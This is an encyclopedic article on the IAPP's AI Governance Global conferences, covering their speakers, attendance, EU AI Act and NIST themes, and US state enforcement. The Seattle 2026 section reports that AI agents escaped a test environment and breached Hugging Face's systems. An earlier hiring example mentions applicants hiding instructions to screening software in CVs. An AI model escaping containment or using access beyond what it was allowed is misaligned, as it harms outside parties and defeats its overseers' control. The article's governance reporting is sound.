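# The IAPP's AI Governance Global conferences: speakers, themes and how they treat AI risk

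## The organiser, the events and the rules they discuss

AI Governance Global (AIGG) is a series of conferences run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership, training and certification body. AI governance means the policies, roles, assessments and checks by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use artificial intelligence. The first conference was in Boston in 2023, and by the end of 2026 there had been six, in Boston, Brussels, Dublin and Seattle. Attendees are mainly lawyers, privacy and compliance staff, technologists and policy advisers, along with the consultants and software vendors who serve them.

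### A privacy association takes up AI

The IAPP was founded in 2000. According to its *About* page, it has more than 90,000 members in 155 countries and has awarded 100,000 certifications. Its older credentials, such as the Certified Information Privacy Professional, are for people who work in data protection, information security, auditing, legal compliance and risk management. Much of that work comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and to write an impact assessment before they process personal data in risky ways. *Key takeaways from IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, describes "explosive growth" in the IAPP's membership and scope since the GDPR arrived.

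On 10 May 2023 the IAPP (2023) launched an AI Governance Center to offer networking, education and certification to people whose employers had put them in charge of AI. J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, argued that privacy staff already had most of the skills. The association supported this with a survey it had run with FTI, a consulting firm. Of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance, more than half were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The IAPP repeated both figures in a letter telling members that its board had approved the Center unanimously. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* gave the example of a company that already assesses what a new product will do with personal data, and could use a similar assessment to check whether an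 automated lending system discriminates.

The survey is good evidence that privacy departments were getting the work, but much weaker evidence that they were the right choice for it, since organisations tend to use the staff and forms they already have. A form designed around personal data may miss harms that don't involve such data.

The Center's first advisory board had 17 members. Five were chief privacy officers, including those of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the rest came mostly from law firms, consultancies, universities and government bodies. Several later spoke at the conferences. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave a keynote in Boston in 2025, and Simon McDougall of the data company ZoomInfo gave keynotes in Dublin and Seattle in 2026.

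The IAPP next turned to certification, opening online training for the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential on 2 October 2023, according to its *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023). Ten days later the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan, a former director of the Responsible AI Institute, as the Center's first managing director. The IAPP (2024) launched the exam on 5 March 2024. The association's total of 100,000 certifications covers all its credentials, with no separate figure for the AIGP. As a rough indication of the AIGP's spread, about 30 of some 210 people on the IAPP's *Speakers* list for Seattle in October 2026 have it after their names, far fewer than have a privacy credential.

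### The six conferences

The first AIGG ran from 31 October to 3 November 2023 at a hotel in Boston's Seaport district, according to the IAPP's advance notice on The Boston Calendar. Marathe (2023), in *In Case You Missed It*, reported that it had filled up at 1,200 people. *The future of AI governance* (2023), by Transcend, a privacy software company whose president spoke there, put attendance at nearly 1,200. The IAPP counted over 600 in Brussels in June 2024, and Forvis Mazars nearly 700 in Dublin in May 2025. The IAPP gives no figure on its page for Boston in September 2025, and mentions only "hundreds" for Dublin in June 2026 and Seattle that October. These figures are too incomplete to show whether the series has grown or shrunk since its first year.

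| Event | Dates, with training days where known | Reported attendance | Main keynote speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston 2023 | 31 October–3 November | About 1,200 | Speakers included Jacinda Ardern, former prime minister of New Zealand |
| Brussels 2024 | 4–7 June | Over 600 | Brad Smith (Microsoft); Matt Brittin (Google); Nick Clegg (Meta) with Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology); Dragoş Tudorache (European Parliament); Shannon Vallor (University of Edinburgh) |
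| Dublin 2025 | 12–15 May | Nearly 700 | Michael McGrath (European Commission); Niamh Smyth (Irish minister for AI); Emma Redmond (OpenAI); Ronan Davy (Anthropic); Helen Dixon (former Irish data protection commissioner); Niall Muldoon (Irish ombudsman for children); Daniel Susskind (economist) |
| Boston 2025 | 18–19 September | No figure | Kate Darling (MIT Media Lab); Chris Miller (Tufts University); Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University); Amy Kurzweil (cartoonist) |
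| Dublin 2026 | 1–4 June | "Hundreds" | Lucilla Sioli (EU AI Office); Michael McNamara (European Parliament); Andrew Strait (UK AI Security Institute); Niamh Hodnett (Irish online safety commissioner); Gill Whitehead (Oxford University) |
| Seattle 2026, joint event | 6–9 October | "Hundreds" | Nick Brown (Washington State attorney general); Andrew Yang (Forward Party); Christof Koch (Allen Institute); Jasmine Sun (writer); Barbara Cosgrove (Workday) |

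The series is known to have met in Brussels only in 2024. People may mistake the city for a regular venue because the IAPP holds a separate November conference there, now called the Europe Congress. North America appears to have had no AIGG in 2024. An IAPP calendar with that year's dates lists Brussels as the only AIGG event, and the association later wrote that the series had "returned to Boston" in 2025.

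The last standalone AIGG was in Dublin in June 2026. The IAPP combined the Seattle edition with Privacy. Security. Risk. (P.S.R.), its conference on privacy and technology. The next European edition will be part of UK Intensive + AI Governance Global in London on 5–8 April 2027. The IAPP will again combine AIGG with P.S.R. in Vancouver on 14–17 September 2027. On the IAPP's list of forthcoming events, the AIGG name appears only in these joint titles.

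The IAPP announced the mergers without giving a reason, and promoted Seattle as a chance to see where privacy, AI and cybersecurity law connect. EDPO, a data protection company that attends many of these conferences, wrote in *IAPP UK Intensive 2026 in London* that Dublin was "joining forces" with London in a larger venue, but this is an attendee's remark. Other IAPP events were changing at the same time. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, noted that the title of the association's main summit in Washington included a subject besides "privacy" for the first time. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote that AI governance there no longer felt like an addition to a privacy conference. Neither linked these changes to the AIGG mergers.

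The mergers make the later events harder to use as evidence about AI, because being listed as a speaker does not prove that someone talked about AI. Seattle's speakers, for example, included an FBI agent and a whistleblower lawyer.

### How a programme comes together

Most breakout sessions begin as proposals from outside. The IAPP usually calls for proposals about ten months before a conference. A panel may have at most four people, including the moderator, and no two from the same company. The IAPP's *Tips for Acceptance* advises applicants to include a chief privacy officer, a regulator or "someone with an operational voice", and to choose problems that privacy staff face daily. Volunteers from the association's regional advisory boards form the selection committee and act as track chairs. The academic group led by the law professor Théodore Christakis had both its proposals accepted for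 Boston, and described the process as "highly competitive" in a notice headed *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 1/2*.

The IAPP keeps some control over sessions after accepting them. For the 2025 Boston conference, it set a deadline for draft slides almost six weeks before the event and required its approval for any change of speaker or content, according to its *For speakers* page.

These rules favour sessions in which someone from a company explains how a process works there. Such sessions are useful to attendees who have a programme to run. This focus probably also means that few panels ask whether a company should use a given system at all, since that question doesn't produce a checklist attendees can use at work.

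The keynote speakers are more varied. The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral" and says it has a responsibility to present "a broad spectrum of voices and perspectives" on the keynote stage, a statement it also put above the biographies on its *Keynote speakers* page for Dublin in 2025. This commitment is to breadth across the series, so individual events may be less balanced. Three of the six keynote speakers in Brussels were senior executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta, while none of the four in Boston in 2025 was a company executive.

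Sponsors help pay for the conferences, and the IAPP's *Sponsors and exhibitors* page offers them a way to "get in front of your core audience". The rules for proposals forbid sales pitches, but the IAPP tells would-be speakers that attending will help them "generate business leads". Vendors also support the Center. OneTrust, a compliance software firm, used the first Boston conference to announce that it had become a "foundational supporter" (*Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier*, 2023). None of this shows that a sponsor can buy a place on the programme.

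The IAPP also sells professional credentials. Attendees of the main conference in Seattle earned 12 continuing-education credits toward keeping an IAPP credential, and the IAPP offered the AIGP exam at a discount after the sessions.

### The public record and its gaps

The IAPP posts slides from many breakout sessions. The page for *Not Just Theory*, a 2025 panel in Boston, is typical, with a short description and a file to download. Slides show what speakers prepared but leave out audience questions and any disagreement between panellists, which is often the most informative part of a panel. The IAPP also writes its own recaps, but in the one for Brussels it doesn't identify which speaker made which point.

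Much of the rest comes from people with services to sell. Castic and Ruehr, both partners at Hintze Law, summarised the first Boston event for the IAPP's website in *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference*. Three years later, four people from their firm were on the Seattle speaker list. Transcend's account was mostly about its own president's panel and ended with an advertisement for its AI governance product. Forvis Mazars hosted a reception on a boat during the Dublin conference and advised readers that they might need "external experts". Such writers have an incentive to emphasise problems that a client can pay to solve, and little reason to report that a session was confused or that two regulators contradicted each other. Their recaps are better evidence of what practitioners thought worth remembering than of everything that speakers said.

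Some sessions have almost no public record. EDPO's *IAPP AI Governance Global North America 2025* praises a discussion of copyright and AI training but omits the details because it took place under the Chatham House Rule. That rule lets people use what they hear as long as they don't identify who said it, so EDPO was stricter than it had to be. Lawyers may well speak more frankly in such sessions, in which case the published record understates their doubts and disagreements.

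### The rules under discussion

Speakers at every event assume some knowledge of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but in practice it sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The next category is high-risk systems. These are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses face few new obligations.

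The heaviest duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, including following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. A 2026 amendment, the AI omnibus, postponed these duties.

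General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises them. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document from 2025, sets out one way to meet the duties for general-purpose models.

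A single product can involve all of these roles. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on another company's language model and sells it to a bank, the model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is its deployer. Much of the practical advice at the conferences is about what such companies should demand from each other.

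The Act rarely sets numerical limits; it requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, without fixing an error rate. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request, and once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, do not carry that presumption on their own.

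American speakers more often start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "map" (identifying a system's context and whom it might affect), "measure" (testing and tracking risks) and "manage" (deciding which risks to treat and how). The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone against it, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

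## The North American events: company risk programmes, federal policy and state enforcement

### Boston 2023: the week of the executive order

The first AIGG met in Boston in the same week that President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (30 October 2023). The order gave federal agencies many tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. That week the UK also hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced an international declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the G7 issued a code of conduct for developers.

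According to the IAPP, Nik Marda of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told a panel in Boston that the administration had obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, taken executive action, asked Congress for bipartisan legislation and joined international efforts such as the Bletchley declaration. Only the legislation would have been hard for a later president to undo. The executive order also affected private companies indirectly, because draft guidance from the White House budget office set conditions for federal agencies using AI, and agencies often buy their systems from private suppliers.

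Russell Hanser came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. That spring the NTIA had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Hanser said it received over 1,400 comments, a large response for the agency, and he drew three points from them.

The first was access to information. Hanser conceded that the mathematics inside these systems is hard to explain, but wanted common rules for what developers disclose in model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose, tests and known limits. Buyers and policymakers could then compare products. Such rules seem achievable even where nobody can explain a model's individual outputs, because buyers can use test results without understanding the mathematics.

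Hanser's second point was that outsiders would need to evaluate some systems, even where this went against a company's interests. The third was that a bad result must have consequences, which might be customers leaving for a competitor, legal liability or regulation. Losing customers is a weak deterrent for many of the uses that worry regulators, because the person harmed, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, is often not the customer and can't switch to a different product.

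Hanser said there were too few trained auditors with enough computing power to do outside evaluations, and expected the government would have to invest. Marda agreed about the workforce and pointed to the executive order's provisions on AI education and on immigration for skilled workers.

Vinhcent Le, a board member of the California Privacy Protection Agency, said his agency was unlikely to issue its own AI guidance soon, but he called the NIST AI Risk Management Framework "very instrumental in shaping our risk assessment requirements". A state agency can thus build ideas from a voluntary federal document into rules that companies must follow.

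Two other panels show whom the IAPP regarded as authorities on the subject. SHIFT's *Live* (2023), a podcast episode recorded at the conference on 3 November, brought together Keith Enright of Google, Julie Brill of Microsoft, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Rob Sherman of Meta to discuss how they approached AI governance. All four were privacy officers, which fits the IAPP's case that AI governance was growing out of privacy work. The episode's published notes don't include their arguments. Montgomery was back in Boston two years later, by then at General Motors.

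A session late that afternoon, subtitled "What We're Missing", featured Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance, Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. The Center's advance notice, *IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (2023), credited advocates with originating many of the field's policy ideas, including ways to define harms and reduce bias. It also presented housing as an area with lessons for AI more widely. Housing was a sensible choice because US law already forbids discrimination there, whether or not a landlord uses software.

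### The company risk programme

Castic and Ruehr give the most detailed public account of what companies were doing. They found that many AI governance programmes had some or all of the same five components. A committee drawn from several departments sets the company's tolerance for risk and reviews proposed uses of AI. The company has written principles and policies on how staff may buy, build and use AI. For each use, it carries out an AI impact assessment, which reviews the purpose, possible harms and safeguards and records the reasoning. It tests for fairness, with its own process or a vendor's tool. Finally, it trains the people who develop, buy or use AI.

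In an assessment, staff first identify the risks, then choose safeguards and define how the system should perform and what would count as fair. If mistakes could hurt people, they test the system before launch. After launch, they monitor and adjust it. Each task needs a named owner, and people inside and outside the company need a way to report problems, much as they would report a security breach.

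An invented example shows how this works. A retailer wants to buy a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs.

1. The committee includes staff from recruitment, legal, privacy, security and procurement. It decides that the tool may rank applicants but may not reject anyone without human review.
2. Under the company's principles, applicants must know that software will read their CVs, and the supplier may not use those CVs to train its own products.
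3. The impact assessment lists what could go wrong. The tool might penalise career breaks, for example, or an applicant might hide instructions to the software in a CV.
4. For the fairness test, the retailer runs the tool on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It shortlists 150 men (25%) and 60 women (15%). Women's rate is only 0.6 of men's, well below the four-fifths that US employment specialists have long used as a rough warning line. The retailer tells the supplier to fix the problem or lose the sale.
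5. Recruiters learn what the ranking means and when to overrule it. After launch, the retailer repeats the test every quarter and reviews complaints.

The programme would let the retailer find a measurable bias before it harmed any real applicant, keep personal data out of the supplier's training set and make someone responsible for complaints. Without the programme, the recruitment department might simply have bought the tool after a good demonstration.

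The method is weaker on harms that the retailer can't measure or doesn't bear. If the retailer doesn't record which applicants are disabled, it can't compare their shortlisting rate with that of other applicants. If most large employers in a city buy the same tool, someone it ranks low for a trivial reason may be turned down by all of them, even though each employer's fairness test shows good results. The tool may also run on a general-purpose model that could help criminals write malware, or that its developer protects poorly against theft. There is no reason to include questions about those risks in a form about hiring shop staff, and the retailer could do little with the answers.

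Castic and Ruehr advised companies to tailor their safeguards to "business risk appetite" and warned that ignoring AI's opportunities could be a bigger risk to the business than using it. A lawyer advising a company would naturally focus on the company's own risk. But the rejected applicant has no seat on the committee, and the applicant's loss counts mainly as a possible lawsuit, fine or bad publicity for the company.

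Castic and Ruehr told privacy professionals that they already had "many of the key skills", since they know how to assess a risk, choose a safeguard and run a process across departments. The example partly supports them. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are familiar privacy work, and a privacy lawyer could write most of the assessment, but the fairness test requires someone who understands statistics and can tell whether 1,000 old applications resemble the ones the tool will receive next year.

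However, privacy teams often did not own AI governance. At many companies a business department owned it or shared ownership, especially where AI was important to the product. Many programmes were short of staff and money, particularly if management saw them purely as compliance. Some teams had found resources by showing how the programme could help the business use AI, but this approach also gives the people who want to launch a product more influence over the people checking it.

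Companies could build on their existing processes. Some had added AI questions to their supplier reviews, or used existing data classifications to decide what staff could paste into outside AI tools. Castic and Ruehr also reported much discussion of the NIST framework, but told companies to adapt whichever framework they chose. Regulators had not agreed on how to assess or reduce AI risks, so a company could follow a careful process without knowing whether an authority would accept it.

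### Disgorgement

Castic and Ruehr singled out one legal threat, disgorgement, which here means an order to delete data that a company obtained or used unlawfully, along with the models it built from that data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had put such orders into consent decrees, which are settlements that companies accept without a trial. In 2021, for instance, it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models developed with its users' photos.

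The remedy covers models because deleting the original files doesn't remove their influence from a trained system. For a large developer, it could be worse than a fine, since the company loses what it spent on training and has to withdraw any product that depends on the model. The retailer in the example could lose its recruitment tool because of something the supplier did years earlier. That gives buyers a good reason to ask where training data came from, as privacy staff are used to doing. These orders came from settlements, though, so it's unclear how courts would treat the remedy if a company fought it.

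### Boston 2025: states fill the gap

By the time AIGG returned to Boston in September 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's order. IAPP's *Reporting Live from the Changing Tides of AI Governance* (2025), a session page, listed Justice Department lawyers as speakers on the practical effects of the rescission and of new guidance from the White House budget office. Congress had considered penalising states that regulated AI. It dropped the idea, but the White House's AI Action Plan still included it. The day before the conference, Senator Ted Cruz said the idea might return in another bill.

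Much of the discussion was about the states. IAPP's *The AI Enforcement Horizon with U.S. Regulators* (2025) announced a panel with Jared Rinehimer of the Massachusetts attorney general's office and Tyler Bridegan, who was about to leave the Texas attorney general's office. Massachusetts is strongly Democratic and Texas strongly Republican, but the published accounts record no real disagreement between the two officials. Both expected to rely on existing laws. Cybersecurity Law Report's *State AG Representatives Disclose AI Regulatory and Enforcement Outlook* summarised their message as a warning that consumer protection and privacy laws still apply to AI, and that a state may take an interest in an activity even if it has no AI law covering it.

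Consumer protection laws can apply to AI because they forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, whatever technology is involved. A company that advertises its hiring tool as free of bias without having tested it may be deceiving its customers. But these laws are mostly enforced after a violation. They don't require a company to carry out an impact assessment or tell applicants that software is ranking them, as a dedicated AI law could.

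Rinehimer said harm would get his office's attention, especially harm involving children. *Nicholas Farnsworth on AI State Regulatory Activity* (2025), published by Orrick, the law firm whose partner moderated the panel, added that enforcers look for leads in the news and private lawsuits. It counted more than 160 AI-specific state laws, and Farnsworth said the activity "raises the bar everywhere". Law firms benefit from a complicated patchwork of laws, but the enforcers themselves confirmed that states cooperate. In *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*, Andrews quoted Rinehimer as saying that "everybody who's doing all of this work talks to each other", and Rinehimer included Texas and California in that group.

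Companies also face private lawsuits. Farnsworth said plaintiffs' lawyers could be "fairly creative" because few courts had decided how older laws, such as those on wiretapping, apply to AI. The risk is greatest under laws with statutory damages, which set a sum for each violation so that plaintiffs needn't prove what they lost. Even small sums add up to a large claim when there are thousands of users.

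Bridegan predicted "a lot of specific laws targeting specific use cases" in the short term, and perhaps broader frameworks later. The experiences of two legislators on another panel help explain why. IAPP's *The Seatbelt Sign is On* (2025) described that panel as reflections on "a turbulent term". Michelle Lopes Maldonado had got an AI bill through Virginia's legislature, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had tried for several years to pass one. In both states the governor was worried about hurting the AI industry.

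Andrews reported that the two drew somewhat different lessons. Maldonado thought public distrust would eventually force action, as more people demanded a say over their data. Maroney was more concerned with tactics. He still worried about algorithms in housing and employment and wanted general transparency rules, but said he might have to describe his aims differently for political reasons. Connecticut had already added provisions on significant profiling to its privacy law that year, a sign that a legislature may accept AI rules in a privacy law after balking at a separate AI bill.

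The forecast has held up fairly well on enforcement. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, following the consumer-protection approach of New Mexico's case against Meta. The forecast missed an important development in legislation. The enforcers expected child safety, consumer rights and AI-generated media to dominate, but ten days after the conference California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable models. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, noted that New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. These laws are also targeted, but they apply to developers of powerful models and require little of a company that merely buys a recruitment tool.

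### Who spoke in Boston in 2025

The IAPP's speaker list for this event had 116 names on 16 September 2025, two days before the conference. The table sorts them by employer.

| Type of employer | Speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' in-house staff | 33 | 28% |
| Vendors and consultants | 22 | 19% |
| Law firms | 21 | 18% |
| Universities and civil society | 16 | 14% |
| Government bodies and legislatures | 10 | 9% |
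| Developers of leading models | 8 | 7% |
| Others | 6 | 5% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The developers are OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind), Microsoft and the Canadian firm Cohere. If only OpenAI and Google counted, the figure would be three. Neither Anthropic nor Meta had a speaker. Staff of software companies such as Oracle and Workday count as in-house unless their job is to sell or build a governance product, so IBM has one person in each of the first two rows. People with two jobs count under law firms if either job is at one, and otherwise under the first job listed. "Others" are three trade association staff, two IAPP employees and a cartoonist.

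The government row overstates the number of regulators. Only four of the ten people in it were state enforcers or legislators: Rinehimer, Bridegan, Maldonado and Maroney. The other six included Nebraska's chief information officer and the security chief of a convention centre authority, whose jobs resemble those of in-house staff. Bridegan and one of the two Justice Department lawyers have since joined law firms.

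About two thirds of the speakers therefore worked for companies that have to comply, or for the law firms, consultancies and vendors that help them comply. Only three of the 16 in the fourth row came from civil society organisations. The count does not measure speaking time or prominence, and academics were better represented on the main stage, where they were three of the four keynote speakers.

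### Seattle 2026: incidents and agents

There is much less on record about the joint event in Seattle. The only published account of a session appears to be Bracy's *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*, which is almost entirely about privacy. Nick Brown, the attorney general, said Washington was "behind where we should be" on a comprehensive privacy law, and named the state's Consumer Protection Act as a main enforcement tool, much as the officials in Boston had. His tone was milder than theirs. When asked why there had been little public enforcement of a 2023 law on health data, he said the law was still fairly new and that he preferred to solve problems without going to court.

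The only records of the other sessions are the programme and some slides. The IAPP billed Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, to talk about job automation, data privacy and government. It billed the neuroscientist Christof Koch to draw on his book about consciousness. The programme gives a fair idea of what the organisers thought attendees needed, but it does not show what anyone said.

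Two breakout sessions were about AI incidents. Companies can usually recognise a data breach because personal data has been lost or exposed, but AI systems make mistakes every day, most of them harmless, and staff must decide which ones to investigate. IAPP's *Harm or Hazard* (2026) promised consistent thresholds for that decision. IAPP's *AI Incident Response* (2026) started from Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, to the authorities. The same event might also trigger reports under EU privacy and cybersecurity laws, and the session offered a checklist for handling them together. It also covered how to protect legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. Lawyers have good reasons to want that protection, but it may keep useful details of a failure from other companies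 that use the same system.

Brian Hengesbaugh, a Baker McKenzie lawyer on the Seattle speaker list, wrote in *Thought for the week* (2026), ten days after the conference, that many organisations had tested plans for cyberattacks but "not many" had updated them for AI. He gave no figures, and his firm advises on such plans, but the amount of time given to basic definitions in the programme supports his view that most companies weren't ready.

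The other main subject was agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. IAPP's *So You Thought Your AI Was Governed* (2026) warned that companies with basic AI governance could still be unprepared for them. The kind of impact assessment described in Boston in 2023 covers a fixed use, but an agent may combine tools and data in ways the assessment does not list.

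Most of the proposed answers were controls on what agents could access and do. In IAPP's *Agentic AI Design and Governance* (2026), a paid workshop, participants were to design an agent and decide which data it could use, how confident it had to be before acting, and where a person had to review its work. IAPP's *Regulatory Crossroads* (2026) added continuous monitoring, logs and permissions for "non-human identities", which means giving an agent its own account with limited rights, as a company would for a new employee. Salesforce's session, IAPP's *Privacy Pros Must Lead* (2026), covered how to buy agents and judge vendors' promises, including what a commitment to retain no customer data guarantees.

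Salesforce sells agents, and two of the four speakers in that session worked for it. The advice may still have been good, but a session on how to choose a product is a poor place to give a seller half the panel. The sponsors of *Harm or Hazard* and *So You Thought Your AI Was Governed* also had their own people on the panels. These sponsors could also receive the contact details of attendees who let staff scan their badges.

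None of these six descriptions mentions the agent failures that were then in the news. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, wrote that reports of similar behaviour by other developers' systems followed, with one account putting the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. Dempsey runs the IAPP's Cybersecurity Law Center and was on the Seattle speaker list, so people at the conference knew about the incidents. The organisers may have settled the programme before July, since the IAPP collects proposals so far ahead. Speakers could have raised the subject during their sessions, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the IAPP's list to answer questions about it.

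## Brussels 2024: regulators, companies and a philosopher on the new EU AI Act

The IAPP held AIGG in Brussels two weeks after the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024. The main speakers appeared on 4 and 5 June. The EU had not yet published the Act in its Official Journal, so none of its deadlines had started to run and nobody at the conference had experience complying with it.

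The speakers also used the word "risk" for different things. Two of the regulators mostly meant harm to people's rights, while the head of the US AI Safety Institute was more concerned with unsafe models. Nick Clegg of Meta talked about inconsistent rules, and Matt Brittin of Google about a lost opportunity. The philosopher Shannon Vallor feared that people would lose confidence in themselves. Of these risks, only harm to rights and unsafe models fit easily into the Act, which is about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

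Large companies were well represented. The IAPP listed nine speakers from Google, Meta and Microsoft, compared with three from the European Commission, but its list omits two of the three officials on the panel of regulators.

### Who would enforce the Act

One of those two was Leonardo Cervera-Navas, secretary general of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. *AIGG 2024* (Andrews, 2024) reports that he considered governance one of the Act's weakest points, which he attributed to a desire to be inclusive and give the member states a role.

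The result was a structure with many authorities. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*, by the blogger poklaszlo (2024), lists four bodies at EU level: the AI Office, a board for AI, a panel of scientists and an advisory forum. Each of the 27 member states also had to name at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market. Cervera-Navas thought the AI Office would at least let the Commission speak with one voice. For everyone else he wanted "clear mechanisms and governance structures", because he thought goodwill would not be enough.

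He expected some countries to give the AI work to their data protection authorities, which already knew something about the subject, but he argued that the two jobs were separate. He said data protection authorities are "kind of constitutional bodies because we are upholding fundamental rights". An AI authority's work was "more similar to market surveillance", the kind of inspection that keeps unsafe toys and electrical goods out of shops.

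Suppose a city buys software that flags benefit claims for fraud checks, and the software wrongly flags an immigrant mother. A data protection authority would start with her, asking whether the city had a legal basis for using her data, including her nationality, whether it had told her about that use, and whether a person had looked at her case before the payments stopped. The authority could fine the city or order it to stop using the data.

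A market surveillance authority would start with the product, and it wouldn't have to wait for a complaint. It would ask the supplier for technical documentation, test results and evidence that a clerk can overrule the software. It could make the supplier correct or withdraw the product, which would affect every city that had bought it.

Either authority may find a problem that the other would miss. The software might pass every product test while the city feeds it data the city has no right to use. Or the city might handle the data lawfully while the software makes far more mistakes about immigrants than about other people. Some cases concern only one authority. A system that controls a gas network, for example, may use no personal data. Wiewiórowski (2026) pointed out in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that data protection authorities keep their full powers over systems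 that the Act doesn't class as high-risk. Wiewiórowski was the Supervisor, Cervera-Navas's superior.

The Act separates the two jobs less clearly than Cervera-Navas did. Market surveillance under the Act has to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. For some sensitive uses, such as border management, the Act requires a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions, to carry out the market surveillance.

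Longinidou's *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?* gives the arguments for and against combining the two roles. Data protection authorities are independent and used to combining legal with technical knowledge. But they already have many duties and too few resources, and a merger could blur the line between data protection law and the AI Act. The Dutch data protection authority asked to become the main market surveillance authority for AI, while Spain set up a new agency. Malta chose its data protection commissioner for certain high-risk systems, according to IDPC's *Interview with MLex*, so Cervera-Navas was right about what some countries would do.

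His own organisation had no choice, because the Act made the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions. It set up a separate unit for the work, and by March 2026 it was considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between that unit and the rest of the organisation. The Act also requires the EDPS to assess certain biometric systems before EU institutions use them. It therefore has to certify some of the systems it will later inspect, which seems a good reason to keep the work separate internally.

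### Rights, growth and the safety budget

Kate Jones runs the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate their work. She said that many people approach AI governance either from ethics and human rights or from economics. More than 50 countries had national AI strategies, but in her view "the groundwork still isn't settled".

Jones is a human rights lawyer, but she said that no perspective could have "a monopoly on AI governance". She had noticed that people at fintech meetings knew little about data protection, and she advised companies to connect their own departments. An economist might be satisfied with a credit-scoring model that lets a bank make more loans with fewer defaults, while a human rights lawyer would ask whom the bank still turns down and whether those people can challenge the decision. Connecting departments would help where the problem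 is ignorance, but it wouldn't tell the bank how to choose between more lending and fairer refusals when it can't have both.

Cervera-Navas had a more basic worry, that companies would treat data protection under the Act as "window dressing", as some had with the GDPR. Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer, who was moderating, answered that regulators had to make the message clear. She expected data protection to matter a "hundredfold" more with AI, and stressed strong security and control over who can see which data. Access controls matter because an AI assistant may be able to search every file that an employee has permission to open, including a salary list that someone forgot to lock. Microsoft sells both such assistants and the tools for locking the files.

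Ben Brook, chief executive of the software vendor Transcend, made much the same complaint as Cervera-Navas when he introduced Clegg's session, saying that "superficial box-checking" would no longer be enough. Transcend's *4 Lessons You Need To Know from IAPP AI Governance Global 2024* (2024) quoted the remark and then recommended a "next-generation privacy partner", a description Transcend would apply to itself.

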